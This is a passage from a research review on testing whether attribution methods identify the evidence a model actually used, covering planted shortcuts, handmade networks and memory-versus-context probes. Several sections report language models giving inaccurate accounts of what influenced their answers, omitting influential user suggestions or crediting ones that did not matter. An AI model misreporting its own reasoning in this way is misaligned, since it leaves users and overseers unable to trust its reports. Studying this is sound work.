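*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests the effect of memory by training three models further on cybersecurity documents, to teach them new facts, and comparing attribution scores before and after. Scores shifted downwards for three methods based on the probability of the answer, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, but changed only slightly for a fourth, which uses the model's internal representations. The methods also ranked the passages differently after training, with an agreement of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

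The paper treats this instability as a fault, on the assumption that a supporting passage should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the fact. That would be reasonable for corroborative attribution, but a contributive score should fall when the model can answer without the passage, so part of the change may be accurate.

In another test, the researchers gave a trained model three passages from its training documents and three from documents it hadn't seen. They adapted each method to label a passage's contribution as coming from memory or from the prompt. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the correct labels recorded only which documents the passages came from. A model can read a fact in the prompt even if it has seen the same passage in training, so a method could describe the model accurately and still get the label wrong.

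### Looking for memory inside the model

Even if a model would give the same answer from memory as from a passage, its internal states might still show which it used. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect this. They had language models complete sentences with a name. If a model could recall the name without help, they deleted it from the accompanying passage so that the model had to use memory. Otherwise, they left it in. The best probe had an F1 of 0.96, averaged over the two classes, compared with at most 0.68 for classifiers given only the text.

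The Berlin question differs because the answer is available from both the passage and the model's memory. A probe attributed 87.1% of answers to such questions to the passage, which Brink and colleagues interpret as a preference for the prompt over memory. However, these answers have no correct labels, and the probe was trained only on cases with a single source. Its accuracy also fell to 0.724 when the researchers put the answer's exact words into an unrelated passage, so it may respond partly to the presence of the answer in the prompt. Those words are usually there when both sources are available, so 87.1% could be too high.

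Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's internal states with and without a passage to tell whether the passage was in its training data. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Yu and colleagues stress that the method doesn't identify the source of any single answer, since a model that saw a passage in training could answer from memory but doesn't necessarily do so.

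### What models say they used

The evidence a model names for its answer can also be closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* found that the evidence vision-language models named matched the human annotation 97% of the time, while the evidence that reproduced their answers matched it 87% of the time.

A model could achieve the higher figure by picking out the images that show the relevant object, as an annotator would, without using any information about what its own answer depended on. The paper says that the comparison doesn't establish what individual answers depended on. The models also predicted their own behaviour poorly. Given only half of the camera views of a driving scene, they typically predicted that seeing the other half would change their answer in 1.8% of cases, but the answer changed in 28.7%.

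Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, examined how a model comes to report the source of its answer. Four models answered short factual questions with a one-sentence document in the prompt, then reported whether each answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Asked for the capital of France, they answered "Paris" whether or not the document mentioned it. In nearly all runs, they credited the document when it stated the fact and their own knowledge when the document was about something else. The models could answer without the document, so crediting it doesn't show that they needed it.

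The researchers then replaced the document after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. In the main experiment, this never changed the model's report. When they copied in the model's stored internal state for the same question and answer from a run with a different document, the report always matched that run. The report therefore depended on something the model had computed while answering, rather than on rereading the document. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this state records that the model used the document or only that supporting text was available.

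#### Training a model to report influence

*Did the Model Use That?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model should name a piece of information only if its answer would have been different without it. In the main tests, the information was an answer the user suggested, and the researchers reran the model four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but repeated that answer in at most one rerun. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or gave the same answer in at least three reruns. They left other cases unscored.

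Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of two error rates: the share of influential suggestions that the model doesn't name (omissions) and the share of non-influential suggestions that it does name (false attributions). Guessing therefore scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but also 65% of the non-influential ones.

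The researchers then trained open models on their own answers, editing only the final line, which states what the answer relied on, so that it matched the results of the removal test. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Its omission rate fell from 100% to 14%, while its false-attribution rate rose from 1% to 14%. Training the same model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning left the accuracy of its final answer at 0.50.

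The gain was smaller when the answer agreed with the suggestion, from 0.49 to 0.77. These cases are the most like the Berlin question, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the model needed the help. In 48 of 50 sampled false attributions, the trained model credited information but would have given the same answer without it.

By this standard, it is an error to say that "Berlin" relied on the passage if the model would have given that answer anyway. CiteControl would count a citation of the same passage as correct and a missing citation as a failure. A system can meet both standards only by listing the sources that support an answer separately from those that changed it. Even then, a statement that no source changed the answer doesn't show whether the model read one, because the removal test detects only changes in the answer.

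## Tests in which the model's true evidence is known

Researchers can decide in advance what a model will rely on, so they don't have to guess. They plant a clue in the training data, check that the trained model depends on it, and see whether an attribution method finds it. Some go further and set the model's weights by hand.

### Two meanings of ground truth

"Ground truth" can mean the features that determine the correct label or the features that determine a particular model's output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and add that a model's output may depend on spurious clues. Faithfulness concerns the features that determine the output, whereas human annotation approximates those that determine the label, because annotators mark what justifies it.

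*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 69 works that compare explanations with human-annotated data and 50 that use synthetic data. It classes the human comparisons as tests of plausibility and the synthetic ones as tests of fidelity (faithfulness). But a synthetic dataset can also identify the features that determine the label rather than those the model uses.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) rewrote sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A classifier has to identify the version. Only the altered words predict the label, so the researchers treat them as the ground truth. They call this a data-centric standard and accept that a model may use only some of these words. One of their baselines scores each word by its covariance with the label across the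 dataset, without using the model. No attribution method scored higher than this baseline. Wilming and colleagues don't present their benchmark as a test of faithfulness, for which this would be a serious flaw.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted to know which attribution methods would help a developer discover that a classifier relies on a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but not in general. They cite earlier findings that sentiment classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Their procedure has six steps:

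1. Choose a type of shortcut. In the simplest type, the token "#0" means that the label is 0 and "#1" means that it is 1. Neither token occurs in the original data.
2. Copy some texts from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy as the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the training data, which grows by 20%. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
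3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly everything right on the shortcut test set and that the second performs at chance.
5. Have each attribution method rank the tokens of each test text.
6. If the shortcut has *k* tokens, count how many of them are among the method's top *k*. This is the method's precision. Also record how far down the ranking one has to go to find them all.

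Gold annotations lack the check in step 4. Models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the examples in the shortcut test sets correctly, while models trained on the original data classified 50% correctly. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels, and the models trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

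Suppose such a classifier is given "The plot drags and the acting is wooden #0" and predicts "negative", which is label 0. An annotator marks "drags" and "wooden" as the evidence. If "#1" replaced "#0", the classifier would predict "positive", so its prediction depends on the planted token. A method that ranks "#0" first has a precision of 0 against the human annotation and 1 against the known truth. A method that ranks "wooden" first has the opposite scores. The human annotation is still correct as a reading of the review, because "drags" and "wooden" justify a negative label.

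### How the rankings changed

Bastings and colleagues also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, "#0" and "#1" indicate the label only if another special token appears in the same text. In the other, both tokens appear and the label depends on which comes first. They also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

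They tested an LSTM and BERT on short film-review snippets, full film reviews from IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the precision of four methods on the IMDB and Wikipedia datasets. The gradient method scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, and gradient times input multiplies that vector by the token's numerical representation. Integrated gradients and LIME have several settings, and the table uses one of the better ones for each model.

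| Model and method | IMDB: single token | IMDB: token in context | IMDB: ordered pair | Toxicity: single token | Toxicity: token in context | Toxicity: ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
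| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BERT, gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

On IMDB, all four methods found the single-token shortcut in the LSTM almost every time, so an experiment with only that shortcut would have shown little difference between them. When the token's meaning depended on context, gradient times input fell to 0.35, the lowest of the four. With BERT, the plain gradient did best or nearly best on every shortcut, although it was often the worst method for the LSTM.

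A precision near 0.50 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method finds one token and misses the other. On the toxicity comments, the plain gradient for the LSTM had a precision of 0.54 when context mattered, but finding both tokens required going down 26 places in the ranking on average.

Averaging the components of BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking its length, lowered precision for the single token on IMDB from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. The researchers believe this choice explains why another study found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. All their own figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

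### Making the clue necessary

A planted clue establishes which evidence a model uses only if the model can't succeed without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark that failed this requirement. In that benchmark, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) paired pictures of dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal. A model did well on the backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. An attribution that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right. Even the background alone could reveal the animal, because cutting out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole.

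Zhou and colleagues prevent this by weakening the original evidence. They keep each label with probability *r*, flip it otherwise, and then alter the input according to the new label. With two classes, a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.5, the new label is independent of the original input, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration.

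A model can also use the absence of a clue. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is a good reason to answer "negative". The true evidence in Zhou and colleagues' tests therefore includes every area where an alteration could appear, even in images without one.

#### Watermarks and other image changes

In one study, researchers trained 100 models on photographs of easily confused bird species, with labels assigned at random. They added a watermark, blurred the edges, or changed the brightness, colour or noise in part of the image. In the 70% of models with test accuracy above 95%, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. On average, it put 69% of its attribution inside areas that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would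 have put 40%.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, later found a similar difference in the language model GPT-2 Small. They attributed sentiment to features inside the model, using pairs of texts that differed by a known change. The AUROC was 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520, barely above chance, for deleted sentiment.

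When the original evidence still helps predict the label, the correct attribution is known only as a range. Suppose *r* is 0.8, so the bird alone allows an accuracy of up to 80%, while the alteration allows 100%. In a perfect classifier, the alteration's Shapley value is then at least 1.5 − *r*, or 70%, of the total credit. Its share may be higher, because the model might not use the bird at all. As *r* rose, SHAP's attribution to watermarks clearly fell, as it should, but its attribution to the other alterations did not.

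#### Articles in beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer learned the rule with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs). Someone who read the attention weights as an explanation would hardly have noticed the only words that predicted the label. The recurrent layers mix information between neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the model may have attended to an article's information at another word's position. This might explain the low weights, and it is also a reason not to treat attention weights as scores for individual words.

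The researchers also tested two models that first select words and then classify the review from the selection alone. Both selected almost exactly the articles, but one version, which could select only a few words, tended to pick the first few words of a review. In a harder task, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, and those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The models still selected mostly articles, but some came from the irrelevant half. So a classifier that sees only the selected words doesn't necessarily use all of them.

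### Setting the weights by hand

Even with perfect accuracy, a trained model may use only part of the intended evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A more recent benchmark, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds and assumes that a trained model uses the whole shape. The background can't help the model identify the shape, but the model might recognise a square by its corners alone.

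Zhang and colleagues instead set all the weights of a network themselves. The network finds the most common colour among several patches in an image. One group of units responds only when the red, green and blue values all match a target colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch affects the output equally, so the researchers know the correct attribution for each pixel. They gave the network 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters so that it would resemble an ordinary image classifier.

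The researchers required an F1 score of at least 0.5 against this known truth. Integrated gradients passed when its blank image was the very dark grey of the true background, and failed when the blank image was black, the usual default. LIME passed or failed depending on how another program had divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it.

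Researchers can also use the known truth to check the removal tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by a test that deletes pixels and by their F1 scores, and found a correlation of 0.61 between the two rankings. They then made the network respond erratically to colours it was not designed to handle, as trained models may do with unfamiliar input, and the correlation fell to 0.47. For a test that inserts pixels, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

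*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a set of small tests, each for one kind of behaviour. In one test, a value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model, but a method that multiplies by the input value may give it no importance. Random labels can show that a trained model depends on an altered area, so Lee and colleagues go too far when they argue that synthetic data provide a trustworthy ground truth only when paired with handmade models. However, random labels can't show which parts of the area the model uses, and a handmade network is better for that.

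### Measuring the effect of each part

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use trained models but don't assume that the models learned the intended rule. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with interchangeable beaks, wings, tails and other parts. The training data include birds with missing parts, so an image without a beak resembles images the model was trained on. They define a part's true importance as its leave-one-out score.

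This definition avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs but not the problem of redundant features. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, both count as unimportant.

The researchers compared nine attribution methods on three kinds of data: silhouettes of the birds, sequences of numbers that trace their outlines, and tables with three variables. No method was tested on all three and came out best each time. The table shows similarity to the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match:

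| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Outlines | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

The gradient's result was near-perfect because the test measured almost the same thing that a gradient calculates. For the tables, the researchers measured importance by lowering one variable by a hundredth of its range. The change in output over such a small step is close to the slope, which is the gradient. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, too, the method most similar to the test scored best.

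The result for silhouettes also depended on which score was used. LIME had the lowest similarity but an area under the curve of 0.932 for separating important pixels from randomly chosen ones, while integrated gradients had 0.510, about the level of chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the image into regions, which helps it separate the bird from the background. LIME still did poorly at identifying which parts of the bird mattered.

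### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that planted clues may be much easier to find than natural evidence. In the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, the clue was a new token that determined the label on its own or with one other token. A large language model may base an answer on many overlapping phrases and on what it learned in training.

Recent work on planted behaviours supports the objection, although it concerns methods that examine a model's internal states rather than attribution to the input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusually strong traces, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three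 behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often, but the training method still greatly affected how easily interpretability methods found it. Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a model would acquire a natural habit.

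In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested attribution methods on six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts in which they knew which example revealed the rule. All the other examples in the prompt fitted two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. Turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" fits only the first, so a good attribution method should rank that example highly.

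Some of the earlier findings carried over. The plain gradient often beat integrated gradients, as it had with BERT. But on larger models, gradient-based methods tended to do worse, while asking the model to name the decisive example tended to work better. A ranking of methods from a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

The same study shows how hard it is to guarantee that a language model's true evidence is known. Leave-one-out did best overall but missed many decisive examples. In one task, the rule was either to pick the letter in a certain position or to pick the odd one out. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B was right 98.0% of the time when the position rule was correct and 0.5% when it wasn't, so it followed the position rule by default. Each rule was correct in half of the prompts, and leave-one-out ranked the decisive example first in 56.0% of them. A low score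 for the decisive example may be accurate if the model would have given the same answer without it, though Ye and colleagues treat the misses as a limitation of leave-one-out.

Defenders of simple tests can reply that failing one is still informative. Developers usually present an attribution method as suitable for a whole class of models. As Zhang and colleagues point out, failure on one model refutes that claim, whereas a pass shows only that the method works on that model. If attention weights are low on the only words that determine a classifier's answer, there is little reason to trust them on a review where the evidence is subtler.

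The reply has limits, because a method that fails on one model or with one setting may work with another. Gradient times input did badly on BERT but found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, and integrated gradients failed on the handmade network only when the method's blank image had the wrong colour. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and try their chosen method on it before analysing the real model. The dry run is most useful if the two models have the same design and the planted clue resembles the evidence the developers expect to find.

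Natural shortcuts, such as ratings in film reviews, could make the test more realistic. Researchers can change "3 out of 10" to "8 out of 10" and keep only the reviews for which the classifier's answer flips. This shows that the rating affects those answers, although the classifier may also have used other words.
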